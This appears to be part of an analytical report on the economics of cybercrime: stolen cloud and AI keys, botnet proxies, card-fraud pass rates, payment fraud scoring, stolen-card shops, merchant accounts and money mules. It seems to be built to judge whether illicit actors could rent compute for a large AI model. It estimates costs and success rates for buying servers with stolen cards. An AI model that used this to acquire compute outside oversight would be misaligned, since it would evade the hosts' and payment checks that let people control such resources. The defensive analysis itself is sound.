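An established cloud customer's login can be worth much more than a hijacked router. A thief can use the account's quota, which may include powerful machines that a new customer couldn't get.

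It is hard to say how often this happens. Google reported in September 2022 that it had found mining on 65 percent of compromised cloud accounts, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure* (2023). That figure doesn't measure how many accounts thieves broke into, and it may overstate mining's share because miners are easy to notice. The magazine also reports that a single attack can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars within days, but this describes severe cases.

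Thieves also use stolen keys to run commercial AI models at the victim's expense, a practice that Sysdig named LLMjacking in 2024. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, which it calculated from the account's maximum quotas and the model's price, not from a victim's bill. This figure is a value for *q* in the earlier formula *L* = *q* × *t*, so the total loss depends on how quickly someone notices the theft. At $46,000 a day, a six-hour theft would cost $11,500, and one lasting a full 30-day billing month would cost about $1.4 million.

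There are few reliable figures on how long stolen keys keep working, but there is better evidence of a market for them. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it accused of using customers' stolen keys to its AI service and selling access to others.

A stolen AI key lets the thief query a model that the provider still runs, monitors and can switch off, but it does not give the thief a machine on which to install a different model. A stolen cloud login might provide one if the victim's quota includes the right chips, but the thief could lose access as soon as the victim checks the bill or changes the password. Mining campaigns on home computers sometimes lasted for years, perhaps partly because the owners received no itemised bill that would have alerted them.

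### What botnet operators and their customers still buy

Infections, mining revenue and stolen keys are mainly evidence of how well ordinary people and companies protect their devices and passwords. But botnet operators often rent servers to control the hijacked machines, and those rentals are evidence of how well hosting companies stop anonymous users.

Wang allegedly ran 911 S5 on about 150 dedicated servers, about 76 of them leased from American companies. The U.S. Department of Justice doesn't specify whether he used his own name or how long each lease lasted. The service lasted eight years, so complaints and identity checks evidently didn't deprive him of servers for long. SocksEscort had 23 servers in seven countries when authorities took them down.

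Police can also seize a botnet's control servers. In the ASOCKS case, police confiscated 200 servers in the Netherlands, and a local host took the network offline under pressure from investigators, according to HotHardware's *17 Million Devices Just Got Rescued From A Massive Global Botnet*. Sality was harder to disrupt because its infected machines passed instructions to each other. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its unusually long life to this design.

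Seizures may not reduce the supply of proxies for long. After Google's action against IPIDEA, the Google Threat Intelligence Group observed that proxy companies that lost their own hijacked devices bought capacity from competitors. *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that after Synthient disclosed how Kimwolf spread, several other botnets copied its method and competed for the same devices.

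Many sellers of hijacked addresses don't try to identify the people who rent them. Frappier and colleagues found no vetting of customers at 911. SocksEscort's customers paid through a platform that accepted anonymous cryptocurrency payments and took in more than €5 million. Spur's *Big Socks to Fill* describes 911's main successor as at least three times as large, with no identity checks. Spur sells proxy detection, so it benefits if the problem looks big.

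A few proxy companies are stricter. Spur told Krebs on Security that Bright Data and Oxylabs require video calls with all their customers. But in November 2026 Google named AppSalt, which Oxylabs owns, among the companies whose software XCPE's infected TV boxes routinely downloaded. Oxylabs may not have known, because proxy companies pay commission to whoever installs their software, and a botnet operator can collect it by installing the software on hijacked devices. Checking customers doesn't prevent this, because the fraud is committed by the people who supply the devices.

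A hijacked home internet address helps a criminal look like an ordinary customer, but it does not guarantee that a payment goes through. Criminals using 911 S5 placed about 2,525 orders, worth $5.5 million, with stolen cards at an online shop for the American military. The actual loss was about $254,000, or 4.6 percent, though card checks were not the only reason, because federal investigators stopped some of the orders. An estimated 560,000 fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits came from the same network, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion. The shop could test a card and hold back the goods, whereas the benefit offices had to pay people quickly during a pandemic.

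## Card fraud statistics and what payment processors detect

The military shop's losses to 911 S5 cover only one merchant, while banks and regulators publish card fraud figures for whole countries, based on billions of payments. These figures come closer to showing how often a stolen card works, although most count only successful frauds.

### Fraud as a share of spending

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* uses data from banks and other payment companies. Fraud on cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus three neighbouring countries, came to €1.3 billion in 2024, 4 percent more than in 2023. About 83 percent of it was remote, mostly online, although remote payments made up only 28 percent of card spending. Criminals took 91 cents of every €1,000 spent remotely by card, compared with 7 cents of every €1,000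 spent in person. About one remote card payment in 1,500 was fraudulent.

Card-not-present fraud in the UK cost £423.5 million in 2025, 3 percent more than in 2024, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. It made up 71 percent of all card fraud. Total card fraud losses equaled 0.057 percent of card spending, down from 0.084 percent in 2016.

Card-not-present losses in Britain fell from a peak of £506 million in 2018 to £361 million in 2023. By 2025 they had risen 17 percent, while the number of cases, counted as one per defrauded card, had risen by half to 3.2 million. The average loss per card fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, so criminals now use more cards to take about the same amount of money.

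The American figures are older and second-hand. *Swiped* (Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues, 2021), a study of stolen-card sales, cites a 2018 Federal Reserve estimate that card-not-present fraud rose by $1.2 billion, or 34.4 percent, after American banks adopted chip cards. That implies an increase from about $3.5 billion to $4.7 billion. In-person fraud fell by $770 million because chips are hard to copy. The estimate is too old to describe American fraud today, but it suggests that some criminals moved online when in-person fraud became harder.

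### Asking for a second proof of identity

European law requires banks to use strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The customer must give at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to their phone, so a stolen card number alone is not enough. The law allows exemptions. In 2024, banks applied the check to about 64 percent of the money spent by card but only 40 percent of the number of card payments, mainly because contactless payments in shops usually skip it.

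The EBA and ECB found that card payments within the EEA had twice the fraud rate without strong authentication as with it. When the merchant's payment company was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times by number. Overall, payments to companies outside the EEA had about 17 times the fraud rate of domestic ones. A criminal with a stolen European card therefore has a reason to use it at a host outside the EEA, such as an American one.

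These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the check. The twofold gap covers all card payments, including those made in shops. Contactless payments, which have very little fraud, lower the fraud rate for payments without strong authentication, while chip and PIN payments lower the rate for payments with it. The gap for online payments alone could be larger or smaller.

Payment companies with low fraud rates may skip the second proof for online payments that software judges to be low-risk. These made up about 29 percent of the remote card payments that went through without the second proof in 2024. Their fraud rate was 0.08 to 0.09 percent by value, close to the 0.091 percent for all remote card payments, although payments judged low-risk should have had noticeably less fraud than average. Perhaps they were safer to begin with and skipping the check offset that advantage, or perhaps the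 software is not very good at identifying safe payments.

Merchants can also charge a saved card when the customer isn't there, as many do for subscriptions and monthly cloud bills. The customer gives the second proof only once, when agreeing to future charges. If a host bills for usage at the end of the month, the customer passes this check before anyone knows how large the bill will be. The fraud rate on payments that merchants initiate this way was 0.15 percent in the first half of 2024 and 0.12 percent in the second, both above the average for remote payments.

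UK Finance reports that criminals increasingly trick cardholders into giving up their one-time codes, and it credits strong authentication with reducing the average loss per card. Both claims are plausible, since the average loss per card has fallen by more than half while the number of cases has more than doubled. Strong authentication seems to have limited how much criminals can steal with each card more than how many cards they can use.

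### From a fraud share to a pass rate

A fraud rate of 0.091 percent is fraud as a share of all card spending, nearly all of which is by honest customers. It doesn't show that banks stop 99.9 percent of fraud, because that would take a pass rate, the share of attempted fraud that gets through.

The fraud share of approved payments doesn't measure how often fraud attempts succeed. Suppose two banks each approve a million payments, including 1,000 fraudulent ones, so both have a fraud share of 0.1 percent. Criminals make 1,000 attempts at the first bank and 10,000 at the second, which stops 9,000 of them. The pass rate is therefore 100 percent at the first bank and 10 percent at the second.

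UK Finance also publishes an estimate of the card fraud that its members prevented, which makes a rough pass rate possible. If *V* is the value lost and *W* the value prevented, the pass rate by value is

*p* = *V* / (*V* + *W*)

For 2025 that gives 594.9 / (594.9 + 1,333.3) ≈ 0.31, so about 31 pence of every pound of attempted card fraud got through.

| Year | Prevented (£ million) | Lost (£ million) | Pass rate by value |
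|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 986.0 | 618.1 | 38.5% |
| 2019 | 1,007.5 | 620.6 | 38.1% |
| 2022 | 974.2 | 556.3 | 36.3% |
| 2024 | 1,190.6 | 592.5 | 33.2% |
| 2025 | 1,333.3 | 594.9 | 30.9% |

This figure is far higher than the fraud share suggests. It covers every kind of card fraud, including physically stolen cards, because the prevented total isn't divided by type. But even if all £1,333 million that banks prevented had been card-not-present fraud, criminals would have succeeded in taking 24 percent of what they attempted (423.5 / (423.5 + 1,333.3)). If only half of it was, they would have taken 39 percent.

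The true rate could be higher or lower. A criminal who retries a refused £100 purchase four times may add £400 or more to the prevented total, depending on how the bank counts. Banks may also count some genuine payments as prevented fraud. Both would make the banks look better at stopping fraud than they are. But merchants' own software blocks some fraud before it reaches a bank, and the total may leave out those attempts.

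The banks also have an interest in a high figure for prevented fraud. UK Finance uses it to argue that banks already do their part and that technology and telecoms companies should help pay for fraud prevention.

BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection software to banks, claim in a foreword to UK Finance's report that prevented losses are "outpacing criminal gains". The table supports this claim when fraud is measured by value, since prevented fraud rose by 35 percent between 2016 and 2025 while losses fell by 4 percent. But the banks supplied both totals, so comparing them is not an independent test of any software. The comparison also leaves out how many honest customers the banks refused in order to prevent the fraud, and a detection figure is hard to judge without that number.

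The share of attempts that succeeded, counted by number rather than value, could also have moved in the opposite direction. The number of defrauded cards more than doubled over the same period, while the value of attempts rose by only 20 percent. UK Finance doesn't count unsuccessful attempts as cases, so its case figures can't show what share of attempts succeeded. Small payments probably get through more often than large ones, which matters for someone who wants to rent a cheap server.

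A criminal with several cards also needs only one of them to work. If each had a 31 percent chance and the results were independent, the chance that at least one of five would work is

1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 0.84

The results aren't independent in practice, because a merchant that has just refused two cards from the same device will usually be suspicious of the third. So the real chance is lower than 84 percent for five cards tried at one merchant, and probably closer to 84 percent for five cards tried at five unrelated merchants.

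### Two decisions on each payment

Before the payment request reaches the bank that issued the card, the merchant's payment processor usually scores it for fraud. The score is an estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent, produced by a statistical model from dozens or hundreds of details. Four kinds of detail carry much of the weight:

- **Card history:** how long the processor has known the card, and whether it has recently been refused elsewhere.
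- **Device:** whether the same browser or phone has used other cards, especially cards in other people's names.
- **Address:** whether the billing address matches the bank's records, and how far it is from the buyer's apparent location.
- **Purchase pattern:** whether the amount and timing are normal for this merchant, and whether the card has just appeared at many others.

The last kind gives large processors an advantage. When a host sees one new customer with one card, its processor may have seen the same card at thirty merchants in the past hour.

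The merchant chooses what to do with the score. It typically accepts payments that score below one threshold, refuses those above a higher one, and manually reviews those in between or asks for more proof.

The model learns from past payments, mostly by treating chargebacks as fraud. Chargebacks arrive weeks after the payment, so the model is always somewhat behind current fraud. A refused payment never produces a chargeback, so the processor rarely finds out whether the refusal was right. Some processors let a small random sample of suspicious payments through to check, but each fraudulent one costs money.

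The issuing bank then makes its own decision, using different information. It knows the cardholder's usual spending and whether the card has been reported stolen, but often knows little about the buyer's device or the order. Banks also look for breaches by checking whether many defrauded customers used the same shop. If they did, the bank can flag every other card used there before anyone misuses it. Aliapoulios and colleagues describe this method, known as finding the common point of purchase.

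A payment with a stolen card succeeds only if both the processor and the bank approve it. The share that passes both checks is probably higher than the product of their separate approval rates. The processor and the bank rely partly on the same evidence, such as the billing address, so a payment that looks normal to one is more likely to look normal to the other.

### Eleven honest customers refused for each fraud stopped

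Suppose 1 payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, and a processor's software catches 90 percent of frauds but wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of genuine payments. Out of 2,000 payments, it stops 0.9 frauds on average and refuses 1,999 × 0.005 ≈ 10 genuine payments, or about 11 for each fraud stopped.

In general, if *φ* is the share of attempted payments that are fraudulent, *d* the share of frauds caught and *f* the share of genuine payments refused, the number of genuine refusals per fraud stopped is

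*R* = *f* × (1 − *φ*) / (*d* × *φ*)

With the figures above, *R* = 0.005 × 0.9995 / (0.9 × 0.0005) ≈ 11.1. Catching every fraud would only reduce it to 10. *R* is high mostly because fraud is so rare that even a small error rate affects many honest customers.

The result is sensitive to *φ*, which should count all attempts, not only the successful frauds in official statistics. If about a third of attempts succeed, as the British figures suggest, *φ* is roughly three times the rate of completed fraud, or 3 in every 2,000 payments, and *R* falls to 3.7. The refusals are easier to justify at that rate, but most of the people refused are still genuine customers.

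Refusing genuine customers costs a host money. Suppose a host charges $50 for a server and makes $10 of profit on it. If the payment is fraudulent, the host loses the $40 it spent providing the server and pays a chargeback fee of, say, $20, for a total loss of $60. In the first example, for every 2,000 payments, the software stops an average of 0.9 fraudulent ones, saving 0.9 × $60 = $54, and refuses 10 genuine customers, losing 10 × $10 = $100 in profit. The host would be better off without the software, even before counting the future sales lost when refused customers never return.

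A host that cares only about profit should refuse a payment when the expected loss exceeds the expected profit. If *M* is the profit on a genuine sale and *L* the loss on a fraudulent one, that happens when the chance of fraud is greater than

*M* / (*M* + *L*)

which is 10 / 70, or about 14 percent, in this example. The host should knowingly accept a payment with a one-in-ten chance of being fraudulent. Some stolen cards get through because the software misses them, and others because refusing everything suspicious would cost more than the fraud.

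### A shop with 19 million stolen cards

Criminals who buy stolen card details also have to estimate how many will work. Aliapoulios and colleagues studied the leaked database of a large online shop for stolen cards, covering January 2015 to January 2019. They didn't name the shop, but their university, NYU, identified it as Brian's Club in its announcement, *Chips vs. Strip* (2020). The announcement mentions 26 million records, while the paper counts about 19 million different cards.

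An unknown hacker had copied the database from the shop, so the researchers checked whether it was real. It contained test purchases that others had made for banks, and 96 percent of its 260,000 bitcoin addresses appeared in bitcoin's public transaction record.

The shop took in $103.9 million before refunds. About 97 percent of its stock was data copied from magnetic stripes, which criminals mostly use to make counterfeit cards for use in physical stores. Card details for paying online were a small part of the business.

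| | Magnetic stripe data | Card-not-present data |
|---|---|---|
| Cards listed | 19 million | 448,000 |
| Cards sold | 7.5 million (40%) | 374,000 (83%) |
| Revenue before refunds | $99.1 million | $4.8 million |
| Median price paid | $13.91 | $12.61 |
| Cards refunded | 1.9 million | 49,500 |

The median price of card-not-present data rose from $5.46 in 2015 to $14.55 in 2018, while magnetic stripe data became cheaper. Only 11 sellers supplied the card-not-present data, and the largest brought in almost 60 percent of the revenue from it. The shop apparently could have sold more of this data if it had been able to get it.

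Unsold cards are weak evidence that banks had blocked them, because new magnetic stripe data arrived faster than customers wanted it. The supply reached more than 90,000 new cards a week in 2018. Customers were also selective. They bought 83 percent of the cards from USAA Savings Bank, 68 percent of the prepaid debit cards, and only 27 percent of the cards from American Express. Aliapoulios and colleagues think customers saw some issuers' fraud checks as weaker than others'. If the customers were right, a stolen card's chance of passing fraud checks varies a good deal from bank to bank, which a national average doesn't show.

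Refunds come closer to measuring how many cards still worked. For 50 cents, a customer could have the shop test a card right after buying it, presumably with a small charge. If the bank declined the test, the customer got the money back, unless the shop had marked the card as non-refundable. It had done so for 55 percent of the card-not-present cards it sold. The refunds therefore came from the other 45 percent, or about 168,000 cards:

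49,500 / 168,000 ≈ 0.29

So at least 29 percent of the refundable online cards were apparently dead on the day of sale. The same calculation gives at least 47 percent for magnetic stripe data. The real shares may be higher, since some customers didn't test their cards and the shop limited the number of refunds per person.

Aliapoulios and colleagues warn against using the refund trends to judge banks, because the shop kept changing its rules. It allowed refunds on 96 percent of new card-not-present cards in 2015, but only 17 percent by 2018. The 29 percent figure therefore mostly reflects the early years. A card that passed a small test charge could also fail on a larger purchase minutes later.

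The shop also tested 20 random cards from each new batch and advertised the share that worked. Cards from magnetic stripe batches with an advertised share above 95 percent had an average initial price of $56.75, compared with $24.23 for those from batches below 40 percent. A share above 95 percent means that all 20 tested cards worked, but the true share in the batch could still easily be as low as 83 percent. For card-not-present batches, the price difference was less than a dollar. Buyers may have been so short of cards for online purchases that they bought them regardless of the advertised share.

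Prices also give a rough idea of how long stolen cards keep working. Magnetic stripe data sold for a median of $18.48 when new and $2.91 after 20 weeks or more, as banks traced breaches and blocked the cards. Card-not-present data kept its price as it aged, so most of those cards presumably still worked. The shop's operators told customers that these cards stayed valid longer because banks often couldn't trace them to a common point of purchase, but the researchers couldn't verify this.

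Repeat buyers accounted for 92 percent of spending on card-not-present data, so the cards evidently worked often enough to be worth buying again for many people.

### What a stolen card is worth in computing power

None of these statistics separates computing power from other goods, but together they allow a rough estimate of what it costs to rent servers with stolen cards. If a card costs $12.61 and works 31 percent of the time, each successful payment costs

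$12.61 / 0.31 ≈ $41

This estimate combines American prices from before 2019 with a British pass rate from 2025, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It is also too high if a buyer can use one card at several merchants. Still, it is more than the $35 a month that MaxiDed's customers typically paid for a virtual server on which abuse was allowed, so someone who wants one small server and has any money of their own gains little from a stolen card.

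Larger purchases reduce the criminal's cost per dollar of computing power. The average British loss of £132 per card, roughly $175, would rent one graphics chip for about a week at a dollar an hour. At $41 per successful payment, the criminal would pay about 23 cents per dollar. Parks mined about 29 cents of cryptocurrency per dollar of service, so a miner using stolen cards would have made only a few cents of profit on the dollar. This assumes that the host doesn't notice anything unusual during that week.

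For the host, the calculation depends on how much it can lose before it stops the account. It can't recover computing power that a customer has already used, so it could check suspicious payments in time only by making new customers wait. Many honest customers would then go to a competitor that didn't make them wait.

In the earlier example, a host that could lose $60 on a fraud was better off accepting suspicious payments. If an account can run up a $5,000 bill before the first charge fails, the same software saves 0.9 × $5,000 = $4,500 per 2,000 payments, far more than the $100 of profit it loses on genuine customers. The host should then refuse payments with more than a 0.2 percent chance of fraud, down from 14 percent. Lenient payment checks therefore make sense for a host with strict quotas, but not for one that sells large amounts of computing power on credit.

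Stolen cards probably work best for small, prepaid servers, where they save the criminal the least money. The host loses little on such a server, and even less if the machine would have stood idle, so it has less reason to refuse the order. Payment checks are likely to be strictest for clusters of graphics chips, which someone would need to run a large AI model.

These figures cover only stolen cards, so, like court records, they miss anyone who gives a false name but pays with their own money.

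## Merchant accounts and money mules

The evidence for a working choke point is strongest where criminals have to receive money. Someone who rents a server only has to send it, but criminals who sell to the public or break into bank accounts also have to receive it. To accept card payments, a seller needs a merchant account with a bank. A thief with a stolen banking password needs another account to send the money to.

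A merchant's bank has more reason to check its customer than a host does, because it has to cover the chargebacks if the merchant disappears. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how banks protect themselves. An ordinary shop might pay under 2 percent of each sale in fees, while a business that banks consider high-risk, such as an online pharmacy, might pay 10 percent or more. The bank also commonly holds back 10 percent of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and the merchant can lose all the withheld money if the account is closed for criminal activity.

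### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the stage at which businesses that advertise by spam have the fewest alternatives. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web links from spam. They followed these to shops selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software, and traced the shops to 45 affiliate programmes. An affiliate programme runs the shops, handles payment and pays spammers a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent, on the sales they bring in.

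The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card. The card issuer gave them the payment records, which identified each seller's bank. Only 13 banks received the 76 payments that were authorised. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, served the programmes advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam.

The 95 percent figure is a share of spam, not of sales, and a programme that sent little spam may have sold a lot. The researchers also assumed that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which their purchases supported with two exceptions.

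Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But a domain cost under a dollar in bulk, and spammers could rent a server that tolerated abuse for as little as $30 a month. A new merchant account, by contrast, took days or weeks to arrange. Even among middlemen who shared their own bank arrangements with sellers, the researchers found none who would provide an account in less than five days.

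Levchenko and colleagues measure the harm to a seller as the cost of the replacement plus the sales lost while waiting for it. Take an invented seller with sales of $10,000 a day. If a registrar cancels the seller's domain and a new one is working ten minutes later, the seller is out about $70 in sales and a dollar for the domain. If a bank closes the merchant account and a new one takes two weeks, the seller misses $140,000 in sales. If the bank was also holding back 10 percent of revenue for 180 days and keeps it, that adds

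0.10 × $10,000 × 180 = $180,000

for a total of $320,000. The number of providers therefore matters less than the cost of replacing one.

The researchers kept buying from the major programmes for another four months. Many programmes still used the same bank, and most of those that had switched went to another of the 13. Only one new bank appeared. This is good evidence that sellers had few banks to choose from, but nobody had yet tried to cut them off from those banks. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to those banks.

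### When brand owners complained to Visa

Companies soon tried a different version of the idea by buying counterfeits of their own products online and reporting the purchases to the card network. The network identified the seller's bank and told it to deal with the merchant or face fines. Visa had tightened its rules in June 2011, raising the fines and explicitly classing online pharmacies as high-risk.

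McCoy and colleagues made their own test purchases for over two years, from 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes. Of 676 attempted orders, 429 succeeded, and 30 banks processed them. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints made from November 2011 onwards, including the date of each complaint and the merchant account it concerned. With few exceptions, a merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

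Each time a programme stopped using a merchant account, the researchers checked how the programme processed the next order.

| Next order from the same programme | After 185 accounts closed without a complaint | After 48 accounts closed following a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Processed at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Processed at a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 21% |

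The complaints forced sellers to change banks, but the share with no further successful orders was nearly the same in both groups. This comparison probably understates the effect of complaining, because every account in the group without complaints had also closed, perhaps due to too many chargebacks or a nervous bank. A fairer comparison would include accounts that received no complaint and stayed open.

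The two trades also differed in ways the average does not show. Among software programmes, 16 accounts closed following a complaint, and orders stopped after 6 of those closures (38 percent), compared with 8 of the 44 other accounts (18 percent). With numbers this small the difference could be chance, but the sellers' own messages support it. One programme told its affiliates in late November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, with some exaggeration, that all programmes selling pirated software had closed. At least two had kept their banks by no longer selling the complaining manufacturer's products.

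Pharmacies withstood complaints better than software sellers did. Complaints led to the closure of 32 pharmacy accounts, but orders stopped after only 4 of those closures. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one large manufacturer pursued every programme and each new account the programmes opened, so no bank could expect to profit from taking such a client. The pharmacy complaints covered a smaller share of a larger and more profitable trade.

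The pharmacies that stayed open still lost money and customers. A forced change of bank could cost a programme more than $1 million in held-back revenue, while a test purchase cost a few tens of dollars. Some pharmacies began asking new customers for identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, and honest customers left. One affiliate reported that only about 10 percent of orders were being completed. Many sellers also had their sales recorded under a false business category, which banks punish severely when they notice it. The share of pharmacy payments with a false category rose from roughly 10 percent in 2010 to nearly 70 percent in the last two months of the study.

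The study ended in mid-2012, less than a year after the complaints started, so it can't show whether the software trade later recovered. The conflict over counterfeit goods in general continued. In a talk abstract, McCoy (2016) described payment processors that had built systems to filter out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators, so some sellers of counterfeits could evidently still take cards four years later.

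### PayPal and the booters

Booters, the sites that sell DDoS attacks, were much smaller businesses than the pharmacies. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) puts the cost of setting up a dedicated merchant account for a high-risk business at about $25,000 to $50,000. A typical booter could never have earned that back, so most used PayPal instead.

In April 2014 the researchers began checking daily which PayPal accounts the booters were using. After about six weeks they started reporting the accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them, along with others it found itself. The researchers followed 23 booters until late July.

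After the reports began, the average life of the booters' PayPal accounts fell from 7.84 days to 3.07. To take PayPal without interruption, a booter would have needed about 119 accounts a year, up from 47. Few managed this, and PayPal was unavailable on 63 percent of the days when the researchers checked the booters, up from 20 percent. Seven of the 23 booters closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

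PayPal's sign-up checks do not seem to have become much harder to pass. The 23 booters used 119 accounts in the seven weeks before the action and another 133 in the seven weeks after it, but the later accounts did not last as long. Two booters avoided long interruptions by constantly replacing accounts, and one of them used 22 accounts that lasted an average of 1.8 days each.

Karami and colleagues caution that they observed the effect only for a short time. Their sample also left out booters that gave up PayPal immediately, so it may understate how many did.

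A hacker later leaked records covering a longer period, July 2014 to July 2016, from vDOS, one of the largest booters. In that time vDOS earned over $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks, according to *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017). PayPal's action began to affect vDOS in August 2015.

KrebsOnSecurity (2017) quotes the main findings. vDOS's revenue peaked at over $42,000 a month just before the action and was just over $20,000 in the last full month on record. In August 2015, PayPal income was $12,458, or 44 percent, below its average for the previous five months. Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, or 71 percent, offsetting about half of the loss. In September vDOS found other companies to process cards, but these seem to have dropped it one after another. Income through them fell from $18,167 that month to $1,700 in June 2016, and by July only Bitcoin was left.

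Monthly attacks also fell, from a peak of just under 100,000 to just under 60,000. The researchers think the attack records, which are incomplete, probably don't include the true peak.

The fall in revenue may exaggerate what the owners lost. An anonymous commenter under the article said that PayPal had been freezing vDOS's accounts for years, and that less than half of the PayPal money reached the owners. If they had kept half of the earlier $28,523 a month and all of roughly $9,000 in Bitcoin, they would have had about $23,000 a month, not much more than at the end. Nobody has verified this, but revenue recorded in a database can include money that a criminal never gets to keep. The fall in attacks is better evidence that the action reduced harm, because it doesn't depend on what happened to the money.

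### Customers who would not follow

Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that vDOS customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin, even though vDOS accepted it. Lizard Stresser, another booter, accepted only Bitcoin, and less than 2 percent of its registered users ever paid, compared with 15 and 23 percent at two booters that took PayPal. The payment method may explain only part of this gap, because press coverage of Lizard Stresser had probably attracted many people who were just curious. Of the 225 support tickets at Lizard Stresser, 42 were from people asking to pay by PayPal.

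A payment company can therefore hurt a criminal business whose customers have trouble using cryptocurrency, even if its operators don't. MaxiDed, the bulletproof host, coped better with losing PayPal because it was already receiving much of its income in Bitcoin.

Some customers who left vDOS may have kept buying attacks from another booter that still accepted PayPal that week. If so, the total number of attacks fell by less than the 40 percent drop at vDOS. This can happen easily, since small new booters soon made up for the sites that police closed in the later domain seizures. The vDOS figures also have no comparison group, so some of the decline could have had other causes.

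Over the longer term, the trade moved to cryptocurrency. According to an FBI affidavit from a later operation against booters, summarised in Intel 471's *Will recent police action deter DDoS for hire services*, booters usually took payment in cryptocurrency, although some still accepted PayPal or Google Wallet. About a hundred booters were operating in December 2022, so losing easy access to PayPal had not ended the business. More people own cryptocurrency now than in 2015, so restricting booters' access to PayPal today would probably drive away fewer customers.

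One persistent complainant nearly closed the trade in pirated software within weeks, partly because few banks would serve the sellers. After most other closures, the sellers found another bank or another way to be paid, though often with fewer customers and higher costs. We can infer little from either result about buying a server, because a buyer can choose among thousands of hosts, whereas a seller of counterfeit medicine had perhaps a dozen banks.

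### Why a thief needs a mule

Thieves who steal from bank accounts face a different problem, because a bank can usually reverse a transfer made with a stolen password. In the US, Regulation E guarantees that consumers get their money back. The thief therefore needs to turn the reversible transfer into an irreversible one.

A thief recruits a money mule, often with the offer of an easy job, and sends stolen money to the mule's account. The mule keeps a commission and passes the rest on by a method that can't be reversed. Suppose $5,000 arrives and the mule sends on $4,500. When the victim reports the theft, the bank takes back the full $5,000, and the mule, who has only the $500 commission left, owes $4,500.

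Florêncio and Herley concluded from this in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) that the thief steals the mule's money, not the victim's or the bank's. They developed the argument in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012). They argue that the thief uses the stolen password only to make the mule believe that real money has arrived, and that finding mules is the hard part of the crime.

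The claim that mules bear the loss depends on the mule being honest and solvent. Threatpost's *Money Mules, Not Customers, The Real Victims of Bank Fraud* describes mules as "witting or unwitting" accomplices. A witting mule can empty the account and disappear, and the bank then bears the loss. The thief needs a mule either way, so the argument that the need for mules limits theft doesn't depend on who bears the loss.

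That limit can be written as a formula. If *M* is the number of mules and *A* the amount each can move before the bank closes the account, the money extracted, *E*, satisfies

*E* ≤ *M* × *A*

Suppose a thief has 10,000 stolen passwords to accounts with $2,000 each, or $20 million in all, and 20 mules who can each move $5,000. The thief can extract at most

20 × $5,000 = $100,000

which is 0.5 percent of the money in the accounts. Fifty passwords would have been enough, and the other 9,950 are worthless until the thief finds more mules. Buying another 10,000 passwords would add nothing, while recruiting 20 more mules would double the takings.

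Florêncio and Herley use this to explain why stolen passwords sell so cheaply. Herley went further in his talk *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong*, calling credential theft "a terrible business opportunity".

Low prices are only weak evidence of a shortage of mules, because passwords could be cheap even if mules were plentiful. In earlier work that Levchenko and colleagues discuss, the same two researchers suggested that underground markets are "lemon markets", where buyers can't tell good stock from bad and so won't pay much for any of it.

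### Whether mules are still scarce

Sales at Brian's Club, a shop for stolen card data, are a partial test of whether criminals had more stolen data than they could turn into money. If they did, much of it should have gone unsold. Much of the magnetic stripe data did go unsold, and someone usually has to put that data on a counterfeit card and use it in a physical shop. Most of the card details for online use were sold.

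The difference fits the idea that people are the scarce resource, since an online purchase doesn't require anyone to go into a shop. But this evidence concerns cards rather than bank passwords, and the growing supply of magnetic stripe data could alone explain the unsold stock.

Buying physical goods online still requires a human, because the parcel has to go to an address. Criminals use reshipping mules, who receive parcels at home and forward them. The same formula applies, with *A* as the value of goods that one mule can forward before a shop or delivery company stops sending to the mule's address. A rented server doesn't need a delivery address, so someone who buys computing power with a stolen card needs neither a money mule nor a reshipping mule.

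Criminals made roughly 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims through 911 S5, and the losses averaged about $10,500 a claim, which suggests that *M* × *A* can become very large. The money had to go to accounts or payment cards that the criminals could use. They would have needed about 56,000 of these if each could take the proceeds of ten claims, or about 560,000 if each could take only one.

Mules were apparently not scarce enough to prevent this, but the case was unusual because many of the supposed claimants would have had no reason to notice anything wrong. More money can move through an account when nobody asks for it back, so *A* was probably much higher than for stolen bank passwords, where the victim sees the missing money and complains.

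Professional launderers could raise both quantities. A network that works for many thieves can spread a large sum across its accounts, and a thief who hires it doesn't have to recruit anyone. The limit would then show up in the launderer's fee. A rising fee would suggest that usable accounts were becoming harder to get.

Counts of mules are harder to interpret. Police and banks regularly announce how many they have identified, but the number can rise because criminals recruited more people or because banks got better at spotting them. If banks got better, *A* may be falling while the count rises. To measure the limit, a bank would have to publish both the number of mule accounts it closed and how much money passed through each one before closure.

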